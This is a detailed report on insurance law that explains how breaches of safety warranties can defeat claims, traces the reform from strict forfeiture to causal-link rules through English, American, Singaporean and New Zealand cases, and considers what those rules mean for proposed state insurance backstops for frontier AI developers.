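# Requiring a causal link between a safety breach and a loss before insurance cover is denied

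## How an unrelated breach came to defeat insurance claims, and why it matters for AI

Insurance policies commonly require the policyholder to keep the risk down, for example by fitting an alarm, servicing a boiler or keeping a ship out of a war zone. For more than two centuries, English law let an insurer refuse a claim when the policyholder had broken such a promise, even if the breach had no bearing on the loss. This regime is called strict forfeiture. Legislators in Britain and some American states have since limited it by requiring some connection between the breach and the loss before an insurer can refuse to pay. The required connection varies between statutes, and "causal-link rule" is the general name for all such requirements. The choice between the two regimes has recently become relevant to AI. Several writers want the state to back the insurance of frontier developers, the companies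 that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some of them want it to ask for safety measures in return.

### A grounded yacht and its fire extinguishers

Strict forfeiture survives in American marine insurance, as the recent case *Great Lakes Insurance SE v. Raiders Retreat Realty Co., LLC* shows. Brody (2024), the trial judge who eventually decided the case, set out the facts. On June 7, 2019, a 70-foot motor yacht belonging to Raiders Retreat Realty ran aground near Fort Lauderdale, Florida. There was no fire. The damage came to at least $300,000, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case. Raiders claimed on its policy with Great Lakes Insurance, which had covered the yacht since 2007. The policy's limit for such damage was $550,000. Great Lakes investigated, found that the tags on two hand-held extinguishers and on the yacht's fixed fire-suppression system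 had expired in May 2015, and refused to pay anything.

Great Lakes then sued in a Pennsylvania federal court for a declaration that the policy was void. Raiders, a Pennsylvania business, counterclaimed, and some of its claims relied on that state's statutes on bad faith and unfair trade practices. But a clause in the policy required disputes to be decided under federal maritime law or, where maritime law had no settled rule, under New York law. The trial judge enforced the clause. The appeals court told him to consider whether applying New York law would violate a strong public policy of Pennsylvania, and Great Lakes asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling.

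In *Great Lakes Insurance SE v. Raiders Retreat Realty Co., LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the insurer. Insurance Journal (2024) described the ruling as the first of its kind on marine insurance in about 70 years, but it was narrow. The Court held that courts must presume that a choice-of-law clause in a maritime contract is enforceable, with a few exceptions that did not apply. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in passing that the fire-suppression system had not contributed to the accident. The Court was not asked to decide whether Great Lakes had acted fairly, or even lawfully under New York law.

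Brody answered the legal half of that question in July 2024, after the case returned to Pennsylvania. The policy contained a promise that any fire equipment aboard was in good working order, which "includes the weighing of tanks once a year, certification/tagging and recharging as necessary." Raiders argued that the equipment worked, that it had bought five extra extinguishers in 2016, and that "as necessary" left the timing of the tags to the owner. Brody replied that if tags four years out of date did not make new ones necessary, the phrase meant nothing. Raiders also argued that nobody could recertify the fixed system because its type was obsolete. Brody doubted this, since someone had certified it in 2014, and added that impossibility might not excuse breaking a marine warranty. She declared the policy void.

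If the insured property had been a building, New York's insurance statute would have let a breach of this kind defeat the claim only if it materially increased the risk of a loss that the policy covered. The section that sets this test exempts marine insurance, so Brody never had to apply it to the yacht.

Raiders is less sympathetic than it first appears. A 2016 survey had recommended having the fixed system serviced and tagged. The company's owner then certified to Great Lakes that he had complied with every recommendation, and wrote "N/A" in the column for outstanding ones. Great Lakes alleged misrepresentation as a separate ground for refusing the claim. Brody did not decide that issue because the expired tags alone were enough to defeat the claim, so the case is still a clear example of strict forfeiture.

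### What the terms mean

Great Lakes was the *insurer*, the company that took a premium and promised to pay for certain losses. Insurers often cover part of those losses by buying insurance of their own, called *reinsurance*, from a *reinsurer*. Great Lakes belongs to Munich Re, a large German reinsurance group. If Great Lakes had bought reinsurance on the yacht, the reinsurer would have owed money to Great Lakes, not to Raiders.

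The promise about fire equipment was a *warranty*, which in insurance means a policyholder's promise to do something or assurance that something is true. Traditionally, breaking a warranty ended or suspended cover, whatever had caused the loss. A *condition precedent* is a term that the policyholder must meet before the insurer has to pay. The two categories overlap, and New York's statute defines a warranty partly as a kind of condition precedent. An *exclusion* leaves stated losses or circumstances outside the cover and involves no promise by the policyholder.

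An insurer worried about fire on a yacht could use any of these devices. It could have the owner warrant that the extinguishers carry current tags, or make a current certificate a condition precedent to any payment. It could also exclude fire damage that occurs while the tags are out of date, which would not have defeated Raiders' claim for the grounding. But it could just as easily exclude *all* damage that occurs while the tags are out of date, and that exclusion would have the same effect as the warranty. This report therefore uses *safety condition* for any term that requires a safety measure, however the insurer drafts it.

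### The English rule and its reform

The rule that defeated Raiders' claim is an old English one. In *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), a shipowner had warranted that his vessel sailed from Liverpool with at least fifty hands. She left with forty-six and took on six more at Beaumaris, on Anglesey. An enemy later captured her. Nobody supposed that sailing four men short on the brief trip to Anglesey had contributed to the capture, but the court held that the insurer owed nothing. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice who shaped much of English commercial law, thought that the purpose of a warranty was irrelevant and that there was no contract unless the owner complied with it literally.

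There was a commercial reason for this severity. An underwriter in eighteenth-century London could not inspect a ship in Liverpool or off the coast of Africa, so he set his price from a description and needed it to be exact. Brody gives much the same justification for the modern American rule, which is that marine insurers find the risk unusually hard to assess and so must rely on what owners promise about the condition and use of their vessels. A literal rule also spares both sides an argument about what mattered, which is useful when the evidence has sunk with the ship.

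This justification has since weakened. Great Lakes was better able than Mansfield's underwriter to check what the owner told it. During the 2016 renewal, it had a surveyor's report that listed the extinguishers and the fixed system as expired. It relied on the owner's letter saying he had corrected the problems, but it could have asked for a photograph of the tags.

Parliament wrote the rule into section 33 of the Marine Insurance Act 1906. As the government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* (2015) summarise the old law, the policyholder had to comply exactly with a warranty "whether material to the risk or not", and a breach discharged the insurer completely from that moment. Section 34 closed the obvious escape, since putting the breach right before the loss made no difference. (The yacht policy was harsher still, because by its terms a breach voided the contract from the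 beginning.)

In *The Good Luck* (1991), a ship entered a part of the Gulf that her war-risk insurance placed off limits, and missiles struck her there. Her insurers had promised the bank that held her mortgage that they would tell it promptly if they stopped insuring her. The House of Lords held that cover had ended automatically at the moment of breach, without any decision by the insurers, so they had broken their promise by not telling the bank promptly. The breach was clearly relevant to the loss, but cover would have ended automatically even if it had not been.

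The 1906 Act dealt with ships, but judges developed the law of other insurance in parallel, and the rule could be harsher on land. Insurers used "basis of the contract" clauses, in which applicants declared that their answers on the proposal form were the basis of the policy, and this turned every answer into a warranty. In *Dawsons v Bonnin* (1922), a firm gave the wrong garage address for a lorry. Fire later destroyed the lorry, and the insurers escaped liability even though the mistake made no difference to the risk.

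Reform took decades. i-law's *Practical Guide to the Insurance Act 2015* traces the effort to 1954, when the Lord Chancellor asked a committee to look at parts of insurance law. Its 1957 recommendations concerned disclosure by the policyholder, and Parliament never enacted them. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took up the subject in 1978 and reported in 1980 with a draft bill. The draft already contained the core of the later rule. A policyholder in breach of warranty could still recover by showing either that the warranty guarded against a different type of loss or that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss happening in the way it did. The insurer could end the contract for the future.

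The 1980 proposals excluded marine, aviation and transport insurance, so they would not have changed the law for yachts, and Parliament did not act on them. A report by the British Insurance Law Association revived the project in 2002. Between 2006 and 2014 the English and Scottish Law Commissions produced a long series of papers, ending with a 420-page report and another draft bill. The Commissions' standard example of the problem was an insurer that could refuse to pay for a flood because the burglar alarm was faulty.

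The Commissions accepted that insurers very rarely relied on technical breaches of warranty, but they worried that an insurer could threaten to do so to push down a settlement. The case for the 2015 reform therefore rested more on principle and insurers' bargaining power than on the number of claims refused.

The Insurance Act 2015 abolished basis clauses in business insurance (an earlier act had already done so for consumers) and replaced permanent discharge with two milder rules. Under section 10, which also applies to marine warranties, a breach of warranty suspends the insurer's liability, and cover resumes once the policyholder remedies the breach. The insurer does not have to pay for a loss that occurs during the suspension, or for a later loss attributable to something that happened during it. Under section 11, the insurer cannot rely on the breach of certain terms if the policyholder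 shows that the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely, given when, where and how it happened.

Section 10 alone would not have helped Raiders, because the tags were still out of date when the yacht ran aground, so the cover would have been suspended. Raiders would have needed section 11, and would have had a good argument under it, since it is hard to see how an out-of-date extinguisher tag makes a grounding more likely.

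One commentator quoted by i-law called the change a risky sacrifice of the certainty that had been prized in business insurance law, and the provision that became section 11 caused difficulty in Parliament. The worry is serious because a test of relevance is easier to dispute than Mansfield's rule, which was harsh but let policyholders know in advance exactly what they had to do.

### American statutes and the marine exception

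American states had started reforming this area much earlier. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, insurers wrote long lists of warranties into fire and life policies and used small departures from them to defeat claims. State legislatures responded with statutes that kept the warranties but limited when a breach could defeat a claim. Texas passed a well-known example in 1913 for fire insurance on personal property, under which a breach is no defence unless it contributed to the property's destruction. Texas lawyers call it the anti-technicality statute, and the label has spread to similar laws elsewhere. New York's provision, the one with the marine exemption, is similar but depends on whether the breach raised the risk.

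These were state laws, and marine insurance had long fallen under federal maritime law, so it was unclear whether they applied to boats. *Wilburn Boat Co. v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Co.* partly settled the question in 1955. Fire had destroyed a small houseboat at its mooring on Lake Texoma, an artificial inland lake. The policy limited the boat to private pleasure use, and the owner conceded that he had carried paying passengers. This breach had nothing to do with the fire. The insurer argued that federal maritime law demanded literal compliance with warranties, and the owner argued for Texas law, under which the breach would not defeat his claim.

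The Supreme Court found that federal judges had not established a maritime rule on the point, and it declined to create one. The majority reasoned that states had historically regulated insurance and that courts were badly placed to build a national insurance code one case at a time. State law therefore governed the effect of the breach.

The decision is among the most criticized in the field. In a separate opinion in the yacht case, Justice Clarence Thomas called the first of those answers indefensible. Treatises had recorded the rule of literal compliance since the early nineteenth century, and at least five federal appeals courts had applied it. He also quotes a modern treatise's complaint about a "crazy-quilt" of federal and state regulation. Thomas seems to be right about the legal history. But his objection is about who should make the rule, and it leaves open whether a houseboat owner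 should lose his fire cover for having taken paying passengers.

After *Wilburn Boat*, the outcome of a claim could depend on which state's law applied, so insurers soon began naming the state in the policy. The U.S. Supreme Court called these choice-of-law clauses the industry's "ready answer" to the uncertainty, and argued that they help insurers assess risk and so can lower prices and widen the supply of cover. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Great Lakes in Action* (2024) reports that a version of the New York clause appears in countless marine policies. It also reports that a federal court in Florida enforced one against a jet-ski rental business a few months after the yacht decision, although neither the insurer nor the rental business was based in New York.

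*Wilburn Boat* let states protect boat owners from strict forfeiture. Seventy years later, an insurer can undo that protection with a clause applying the law of a state that chose not to extend it to boats.

### A state backstop for frontier AI

When Great Lakes refused to pay, the loss fell on the company that had neglected the extinguishers. If an insurer refused to pay an AI developer's claim, the loss could instead fall on the victims, who had no part in the breach and probably never heard of the safety condition. Liability insurance covers harm that the policyholder does to others, and if that harm is large enough, the policyholder cannot fully compensate the victims without the insurer's money. Such a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it owes more in damages than it has.

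Private cover is small compared with the losses that worry people. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts OpenAI's cover at a reported $300 million or so, and the limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors in the registration statement for its planned share offering that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company has legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a document, but those policy limits are still far below a loss in the tens of billions.

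This is why there is interest in *public reinsurance*, meaning reinsurance that a state provides or guarantees, usually for losses too large for private insurers, and in similar schemes. One of the more detailed designs does without insurers. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a government indemnity that every developer above a certain scale of training would have to buy. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, which would rise with the computing power used (adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) and with the estimated risk. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including developers, scored to reward answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted. Trout wants carelessness to cost developers money before anything goes wrong. He faults the federal nuclear indemnity for charging by a plant's maximum power output,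 which gave operators no reason to take more care once they had settled the design. He also concedes that, under any design, the government would be judgment-proof too in a truly existential disaster.

Stetler (2025), in the working paper *Reinsuring AI*, proposes keeping insurers involved and dividing cover into three tiers. Frontier developers would have to carry private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federally backed reinsurance would cover extreme events. The paper also proposes "adaptive eligibility criteria", which would make access to the scheme depend on standards that change with the technology.

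The most recent proposal is also the closest to the problem of the yacht. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sketch a layered scheme in which private insurance and the industry bear the first part of a catastrophic loss and the government covers the rest. They argue that the government is already exposed, because it cannot credibly promise not to step in after a disaster. If it commits in advance, they say, it can at least get something in return, such as security requirements, transparency mandates or premium contributions. The 37 authors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, though most do not vouch for every claim. Trout, the corresponding author, now works for a firm that insures AI systems, so he has an interest in the market he describes.

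A security requirement attached to public money is a safety condition, so somebody will have to decide what happens when a developer breaches it. The report's discussion of backstops leaves that open. The developer might lose all cover, pay a penalty, or lose cover only when the breach had some bearing on the catastrophe. Trout's earlier scheme largely avoids the question because it relies on the price of cover and hardly at all on conditions. But a government that pays for disasters is unlikely to be satisfied with price alone.

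It also matters whom the state pays. A state "backstop" can be an indemnity, which covers the developer's own liability, or reinsurance, which reimburses the developer's insurer. For example, if a developer owes victims $20 billion and has $2 billion of private cover, and the state has agreed to bear everything above $500 million, an indemnity for the developer pays $19.5 billion. Reinsurance of the private policy pays the insurer $1.5 billion, and the developer still owes $18 billion that it may not have. Reinsurance helps victims chiefly by making insurers willing to write larger policies. Trout prefers indemnity because it lets the government act on the developer's incentives directly rather than through an insurer. If the developer breaches a safety condition, there is one agreement to consult under an indemnity but two under reinsurance, and their terms may differ.

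As of October 2026, the United States appears to have no federal reinsurance or indemnity scheme for AI catastrophes, and no bill to create one has surfaced. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* judged the competing AI proposals in Congress unlikely to advance in the near term, with liability for frontier development unresolved. It noted that some people in government and industry oppose shielding developers at all, arguing that fear of liability is what makes them careful. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* lists incident reporting and a federal standards centre among the contents of a June 2026 House draft, but no federal backstop. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* mentions none in its account of Anthropic's own draft either. CSIS advises Congress to prepare a layered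 federal backstop but introduce it in stages. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, asks for something more modest, a federal exercise in pricing severe AI risks like the one insurers already carry out for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's new AI task force, suggested in a social-media post that insurance could help enforce the AI industry's voluntary agreement on internal controls. The Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that he said an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety issue reported internally under the agreement to deny cover to a company's directors and officers.

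## Which safety terms the rule covers

Section 11 would probably have saved Raiders' claim for the grounded yacht, but it does not excuse every irrelevant breach. If somebody insures a car for private use and then uses it as a taxi, the insurer can fairly object that it never agreed to insure a taxi, even if the car was parked when it was damaged. Section 11(1) separates that sort of restriction from a promise to fit window locks. It covers a term if complying with it would generally reduce the risk of a certain type of loss, or of loss in a certain place or during a certain period, but it excludes "a term defining the risk as a whole". The broken term must fall within section 11(1) before the policyholder can argue, under section 11(3), that the breach could not have increased the risk of the actual loss.

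### The purpose of the term

The government's notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* explain that the words "would tend to reduce the risk" allow a court to assess a term's purpose objectively. The court asks what sorts of loss compliance would make less likely, so the insurer's private reasons for including the term should not matter. A window lock reduces the risk of a particular kind of loss, burglary. A night watchman reduces losses at a particular time, and a locked gate around one storage yard reduces losses at a particular location.

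The label on the term should not matter either. Section 10, which suspends cover during a breach, applies only to warranties. According to the notes, section 11 can also apply to conditions precedent and exclusions if they relate to a particular type, place or time of loss. An insurer therefore gains little by replacing a warranty that the burglar alarm works with an exclusion of all losses while the alarm is out of order.

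Some terms fail this step because they have nothing to do with preventing losses. The English and Scottish Law Commissions gave terms about paying the premium as an example in the final report that led to the Act. A duty to report a claim promptly is probably another, since it arises only after the loss. Section 11 does not help a policyholder who breaks one of these terms, however harmless the breach.

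Terms that reduce the risk of many kinds of loss are harder to classify. Gürses (2018), in *Risk definition in insurance law*, imagines a yacht whose owner has warranted that it will be fully crewed at all times. The master leaves, the owner takes two months to find another, and the yacht catches fire in the meantime. A full crew reduces the risk of fire, but also of collision, grounding and theft. Read literally, the statute covers the warranty, because each of these is a particular kind of loss. But because the warranty affects the risk of nearly every loss, it could also be seen as describing what the insurer agreed to insure.

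### The risk as a whole

The government's notes give one example of a term that defines the risk as a whole, a requirement that a property or vehicle not be used commercially. The Law Commissions had discussed the same example using an old Scottish case, *Murray v Scottish Automobile and General Insurance Co*. The owner had insured a vehicle for pleasure use but regularly hired it out, and it was damaged in the garage overnight between two days of hire. The court held that the insurer owed nothing. The Commissions agreed, reasoning that commercial policies cost more and that an insurer could not price its risks if a customer with the cheaper policy could recover for every loss not directly related to the commercial use.

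This limits the reform more than it may seem. The houseboat policy in *Wilburn Boat* allowed only private pleasure use. If English law had governed it, section 11 would probably not have helped the owner, who would have had to rely on section 10 and argue that cover had resumed once he stopped carrying paying passengers.

The Commissions' second example is harder to justify. They thought a requirement about a ship's class, the standard to which a specialist society has certified it, also defines the risk as a whole, because class affects the insurer's overall assessment. But class is partly evidence that somebody has looked after the ship. It is not obvious why a requirement about class would define the whole risk when a requirement for a current safety certificate would not.

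Gürses tries to draw the line between terms that define the risk and terms that merely mitigate it. A restaurant's promise to inspect its kitchen equipment every three months matters to the risk of fire, but she thinks it is unlikely to define the risk as a whole. In *Newcastle Fire Insurance Co v Macmorran* (1815), by contrast, the owner of a cotton and woollen mill had warranted that it was "first class", a category for which the insurer charged less. Gürses treats that description of the property as a risk-defining term because it identifies what the insurer agreed to insure.

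Gürses reads broadly the exception in section 11 for terms that define the risk "as a whole". In *Farr v Motor Traders' Mutual* (1920), a cab owner had stated that each of his two taxis would work only one shift a day. While one was under repair, the other briefly worked two. The court held that the statement described the risk, so cover stopped during the double shifts and resumed afterwards. Gürses suggests that such a term would fall outside section 11 today, and that the words "as a whole" may therefore not add much. In *De Hahn v Hartley*, the insured promised that a ship would have fifty hands, but it left Liverpool with forty-six. She thinks that promise would probably define the risk too.

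If she is right, section 11 would not have saved De Hahn's policyholder. Section 10 might have, because the ship took on the extra men before the enemy captured it, and doing so would have restored the cover. But a broad exception would be dangerous for policyholders still in breach when the loss happened, because insurers could describe a building by its sprinklers, or a ship by its crew's qualifications, and so turn many ordinary safety conditions into descriptions of the risk.

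### The capsized rig

*2025 SGHC 82* (2025), the Singapore High Court's decision in *OCBC v ArgoGlobal*, contains the fullest judicial discussion of the exception. The case concerned the Teras Lyza, an offshore rig on its maiden voyage. A tug began towing the rig from Vietnam to Taiwan on May 30, 2018. Six days later it began to lean, and about two hours after that it capsized. The owners had it sunk in deep water in August. OCBC, the bank that held the mortgage on the rig, claimed US$56 million from five insurers under a policy governed by English law.

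The insurers relied on three warranties, among many other defences. The first required compliance with all statutory and regulatory requirements on the rig's seaworthiness. The second required that arrangements for moving the rig follow standard operational procedures. The third required the surveyors Techwise to review the tug, the towing arrangements, the crew's competence and the route, and the owners to follow all of Techwise's recommendations.

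The judge, Kwek Mean Luck, found no breach of the warranties. The insurers complained, for instance, that nobody had obtained two independent weather forecasts before departure, but the towing manual required two forecasts only during the tow. They also complained that Techwise had not surveyed the crew's competence, but its reports listed the crew's certificates and experience. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether section 11 covered the warranties, but he discussed the question briefly, using expert evidence from two English barristers, who disagreed.

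Steven Berry, the insurers' expert, argued that a term defines the risk as a whole if it affects the insurer's overall assessment, for example when it sets the premium. On his view, section 11 exists for utterly irrelevant breaches, such as a missing sprinkler in a factory that a typhoon destroys, and would not have applied to any of the three warranties.

Guy Blackwood, the bank's expert, argued that the exception covers only terms so fundamental and extensive that they define the risk the insurer is taking on. He gave geographical limits and restrictions on use as examples. If the tug had taken the rig somewhere other than her intended destination, or the rig had stopped on the way to drill, the insurers would have faced a different kind of risk from the one they accepted.

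The judge inclined towards Blackwood's view, and thought that none of the three warranties was fundamental or extensive enough to define the risk as a whole. He was probably right to reject Berry's test, since almost every safety condition affects an insurer's assessment in some way. An insurer may give a discount for a burglar alarm, but the Law Commissions' standard example of what they wanted to fix was an insurer refusing a flood claim because the alarm was faulty. Berry's test also confuses whether a term is relevant to a loss with whether it defines the risk as a whole. The first depends on the loss, since a sprinkler warranty is highly relevant to a fire and irrelevant to a typhoon, but the second ought to be answerable before any loss has happened.

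However, the Commissions' report supports Berry's reading more than the judge acknowledged. The Commissions said that a ship's class matters because it affects the insurer's "overall assessment of the risk", which is close to Berry's test. Blackwood's test accounts for private use more easily than for class.

The ruling is also weak authority. It was obiter, meaning that the judge did not need the point to reach his result, and no Singapore decision binds an English court. He based his preference strictly on the two experts' views. Quadrant Chambers' *OCBC v. ArgoGlobal Underwriting*, a summary of the case for practitioners, says that he accepted the bank's evidence, which is somewhat stronger than his own statement that he inclined towards it.

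The Singapore Court of Appeal then reversed the result in March 2026. In *Argoglobal Underwriting Asia Pacific Pte Ltd and others v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp* (2026), it held that the bank had not proved that a peril of the sea caused the capsize, or that the damage was severe enough to count as a total loss. It agreed with the judge that nobody had breached the warranties, but expressly declined to comment on whether he had understood "risk as a whole" correctly.

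CPB Law's *Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp Ltd v Argoglobal Underwriting Asia Pacific Pte Ltd*, written a month before the reversal, warned that the narrow reading could trouble underwriters who regard operational warranties as central to the bargain, because courts might apply section 11 even to warranties that are plainly critical to preventing losses. This worry is easy to overstate, because a policyholder relying on section 11 must still show that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss. If a warranty is critical to preventing capsizes, a policyholder who breaches it will struggle to show that after a capsize. But the insurer can no longer refuse the claim on the breach alone.

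### An inspection without a certificate

The High Court in London first considered section 11 in July 2024, in *MOK Petro Energy FZC v Argo (No 604) Limited & Ors*. The oil trader MOK had shipped a cargo of petrol blended with methanol from Oman to Yemen in 2017. About nine tonnes of water got into the cargo during loading. Too much water makes such a blend separate into layers, and the Yemeni authorities rejected the cargo after seeing layers in their samples.

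MOK claimed against a group of London reinsurers that were directly liable to it under the policy. It lost because Mrs Justice Dias found that the blend had never met its specification and would have been unmarketable even without the extra water, so the water had not reduced its value. She went on to discuss the reinsurers' other defence, breach of warranty, because the parties had spent so much of the trial on it. Her remarks on section 11 are therefore also obiter.

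The warranty required a recognised surveyor to carry out a survey at the port, including "inspection/certification of the cleanliness" of the ship's tanks and of the pipelines between ship and shore. The surveyor's inspector opened a drain valve at the lowest point of each pipeline, tapped the pipes and listened for a hollow sound. His firm also asked the terminal what the pipes had carried before. Dias was prepared to accept this as a sufficient inspection. But nobody certified the pipelines until March 2023, nearly six years after loading and well into the lawsuit. She held that the warranty required both an inspection and a certificate within a reasonable time, so MOK had broken it. She added that reinsurers could rely on a breach "no matter how technical the argument might be."

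MOK then relied on section 11. Its barrister, Blackwood, who was later the bank's expert in Singapore, argued that the only breach was the missing certificate, which could not have let water into the petrol. Dias rejected this. She said that where a policyholder can break a term in more than one way, section 11 does not require a court to look only at the particular breach. The section is about the effect of complying with the entire term. Nobody seriously disputed that a full survey, with inspection and certificate, could reduce the risk of water contamination. Failing to comply with the warranty could therefore have increased the risk of the loss that happened, so section 11 did not help MOK.

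The law firm HSF Kramer pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with a passage in the government's notes that the judgment did not quote. According to that passage, an insurer should be able to rely on a breach only if it "could potentially have had some bearing on the risk" of the actual loss. The breach in MOK's case was the missing certificate, which the firm observed could not have caused or contributed to the contamination.

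The wording of the Act is also consistent with MOK's reading. Section 11(1) refers to compliance with the term, which does suggest the whole term. But the test in section 11(3) is whether "the non-compliance" could have increased the risk "in the circumstances in which it occurred". "The non-compliance" is naturally read as the breach that actually happened, and one of the circumstances in MOK's case was that somebody had inspected the pipes. Dias relied on a different passage of the notes, which explains that the breach need not have caused the loss. But that passage concerns how strong the connection must be, and does not settle whether a court should look for a connection with the whole term or with the part that the policyholder broke.

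Dias's reasoning about timing also has a gap. Under section 10, an insurer remains liable for losses that happen before a breach. Dias noted that, without evidence of how long a surveyor reasonably has to issue a certificate, it was unclear whether the contamination happened before or after the breach. She nevertheless concluded that the breach would have defeated the claim against the reinsurers, apparently assuming that the contamination happened afterwards.

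A certificate does, however, give the insurer evidence that somebody did the work, and a surveyor who knows that he must sign one may look harder. Dias thought it likely that nobody had told MOK's surveyors to check the pipelines for cleanliness at all. The experts agreed that the surveyors could have tested samples of the cargo as it came through. A court that looked only at the missing certificate might therefore still have found that its absence could have increased the risk. The court would have had to decide that question, but it is irrelevant under the whole-term reading.

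Until a higher court considers the point, policyholders have good reason to prefer several narrow promises to one broad one. The warranty that Raiders broke in the yacht policy covered only fire equipment, so complying with even the whole term would not have made a grounding less likely. Suppose the policy had instead contained one warranty that all safety equipment, including the extinguishers, navigation lights and depth sounder, was in working order and carried current certificates. Complying with that whole warranty would make a grounding less likely, because a depth sounder warns of shallow water. On Dias's reading, the expired extinguisher tags would then defeat the claim, even if the depth sounder had worked perfectly. If the insurer had split the same requirements into three warranties, Raiders would have broken only the one about extinguishers and could have recovered.

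A court could avoid this result by treating the items in a long clause as separate terms, since the Act does not define a "term". Dias came close to this argument when she called certification an "independent and discrete part of the warranty". But she used that description to find a breach, and treated the warranty as a single unit when she applied section 11. Whether a clause counts as one term or several could matter a great deal to an AI developer that promised, in one clause, to follow its entire safety framework.

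### Promises and proof in America

The American statutes differ in scope, because many of them apply only when the policyholder has breached a policy term. The Texas anti-technicality statute refers to "a breach or violation by the insured", and the court based its decision on those words in *Bob Greene, as Next Friend of Lewayne Greene v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2014).

LaWayne Greene moved out of her house in Irving, Texas, and into a retirement community in June 2007. She told her insurer, Farmers, that she was going to sell the house. In November a fire spread from a neighbouring property and damaged the house. Her policy suspended cover for the house sixty days after it became vacant, so Farmers refused to pay. Both sides agreed that the vacancy had nothing to do with the fire.

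The Texas Supreme Court sided with Farmers. It reasoned that breaking a contract means failing to do what one promised, and Greene had never promised to stay in her house. The policy only specified what would happen if she left. She had therefore breached nothing, and the statute did not apply. Greene objected that it was absurd to let a policyholder who broke a promise recover when she, who had kept all of hers, could not. The court conceded that this argument had some appeal when the vacancy clause was read alone. But it replied that the policy as a whole insured a home the owner lived in, and that she could have paid extra for cover during a longer vacancy.

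The court also addressed *Puckett* (1984), its earlier decision about an aeroplane policy that suspended cover while the plane lacked a current airworthiness certificate. The owner missed an annual inspection, the certificate lapsed, and the plane then crashed because of pilot error. The court made the insurer pay, reasoning that letting it rely on a technicality would violate public policy. In Greene's case, the court said that the vacancy clause was not a technicality, that she had not breached it, and that a state agency had written it into the standard form.

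Justice Boyd agreed with the result but complained that the court had left no logical basis for predicting its next decision. In four earlier cases, mostly about late notice of claims and settlements made without the insurer's consent, the court had required insurers to show that the policyholder's conduct had harmed them. He thought that the terms in those cases also defined the scope of the cover. This seems right, because an insurer can nearly always rewrite "you must do X" as "we cover you while you do X".

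Nebraska's highest court has held that an insurer cannot avoid the causation rule by wording a condition as an exclusion. Under the state's statute, breach of a "warranty or condition" defeats a claim only if the breach exists at the time of the loss and contributes to it. In *Devese v. Transguard Ins. Co.* (2011), the policy covered a truck driver, Stephen O'Bryant, against accidents at work, but a clause listed under exclusions denied benefits for any loss while he was driving without a valid commercial licence. He died in a collision while his licence was suspended because of an unpaid court judgment over an earlier accident.

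The court accepted that the policy's words required the driver to have a licence for cover to apply, whatever caused the crash. But it held that the clause was a condition, regardless of its label, because it required the driver to avoid an increased danger after cover had begun. A true exclusion identifies a type of loss that the policy never covered. The court saw no meaningful difference between excluding cover unless a driver has a licence and granting cover if he has one.

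The court then distinguished being qualified to drive from having proof of it. The licence was proof, and O'Bryant had lost it over a debt, not because of his driving. The insurer could have excluded crashes caused by unqualified drivers. Instead it required a licence in all circumstances, a condition broader than the risk it was worried about, and the court thought the statute was meant for such conditions. On this point it drew on the law professor Works (1982), who had examined which conditions the statute should cover. The court sent the case back for the insurer to show that the missing licence had contributed to the crash.

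The Nebraska court's approach is almost the opposite of Dias's approach to the uncertified pipelines. She let a lack of proof defeat the claim because the term requiring that proof had a relevant purpose. The Nebraska court asked whether the lack of proof reflected a real lack of skill, and whether that lack had mattered to the loss. Its approach seems fairer to policyholders, but it makes certificates less useful to insurers, who ask for them largely to avoid having to investigate.

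The two states also disagree about empty buildings. In 2010 the Nebraska court had held that a vacancy clause was a condition covered by the statute, so Greene's house would probably have been covered there. The Nebraska case involved an Omaha tower whose owner had moved out most of the tenants for renovations. A maintenance engineer shut down the boiler in January without draining the pipes, which froze and burst. The policy did not cover water damage in a building vacant for more than sixty days. According to FindLaw's report of a later appeal, *D & S Realty, Inc. v. Markel Insurance Company*, a second jury found that the vacancy had not contributed to the damage and awarded about $784,000. The insurer challenged how the loss was measured.

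### Naming the exempt terms

Legislators can avoid some of these arguments by listing the terms that their rule does not cover. The 2013 version of Iowa's statute, *Conditions and stipulations invalidating policy*, let policyholders recover if they showed that a breach did not contribute to the loss, but it exempted terms about vacancy, other insurance on the same property, ownership, and debts secured on the property. In Iowa, Greene would have lost under the vacancy exemption, without any debate about the meaning of "breach".

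New Zealand takes the same approach for vehicles. Under its Insurance Law Reform Act 1977, a policyholder can recover despite an exclusion for circumstances that raise the risk, if they prove that those circumstances did not cause or contribute to the loss. Insurers found this awkward for exclusions based on statistics. For example, an insurer might exclude drivers under 25, who crash more often as a group, and charge a lower premium in return. If a lorry hits a 20-year-old's car from behind while she is waiting at a red light, her age did not contribute to the crash, so the insurer must pay even though it never charged for young drivers.

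The country's Contracts of Insurance Act 2024 keeps the rule but exempts certain terms. An insurer will be able to enforce terms about the age, identity, qualifications or experience of whoever drives a vehicle, flies an aircraft or operates a ship, whether or not the breach had any bearing on the loss. The same goes for limits on the geographical area of cover and on the commercial use of vehicles, aircraft and ships. The Act received royal assent in November 2024, and its main provisions take effect by November 2027. Until they do, the 1977 rule continues without these exemptions.

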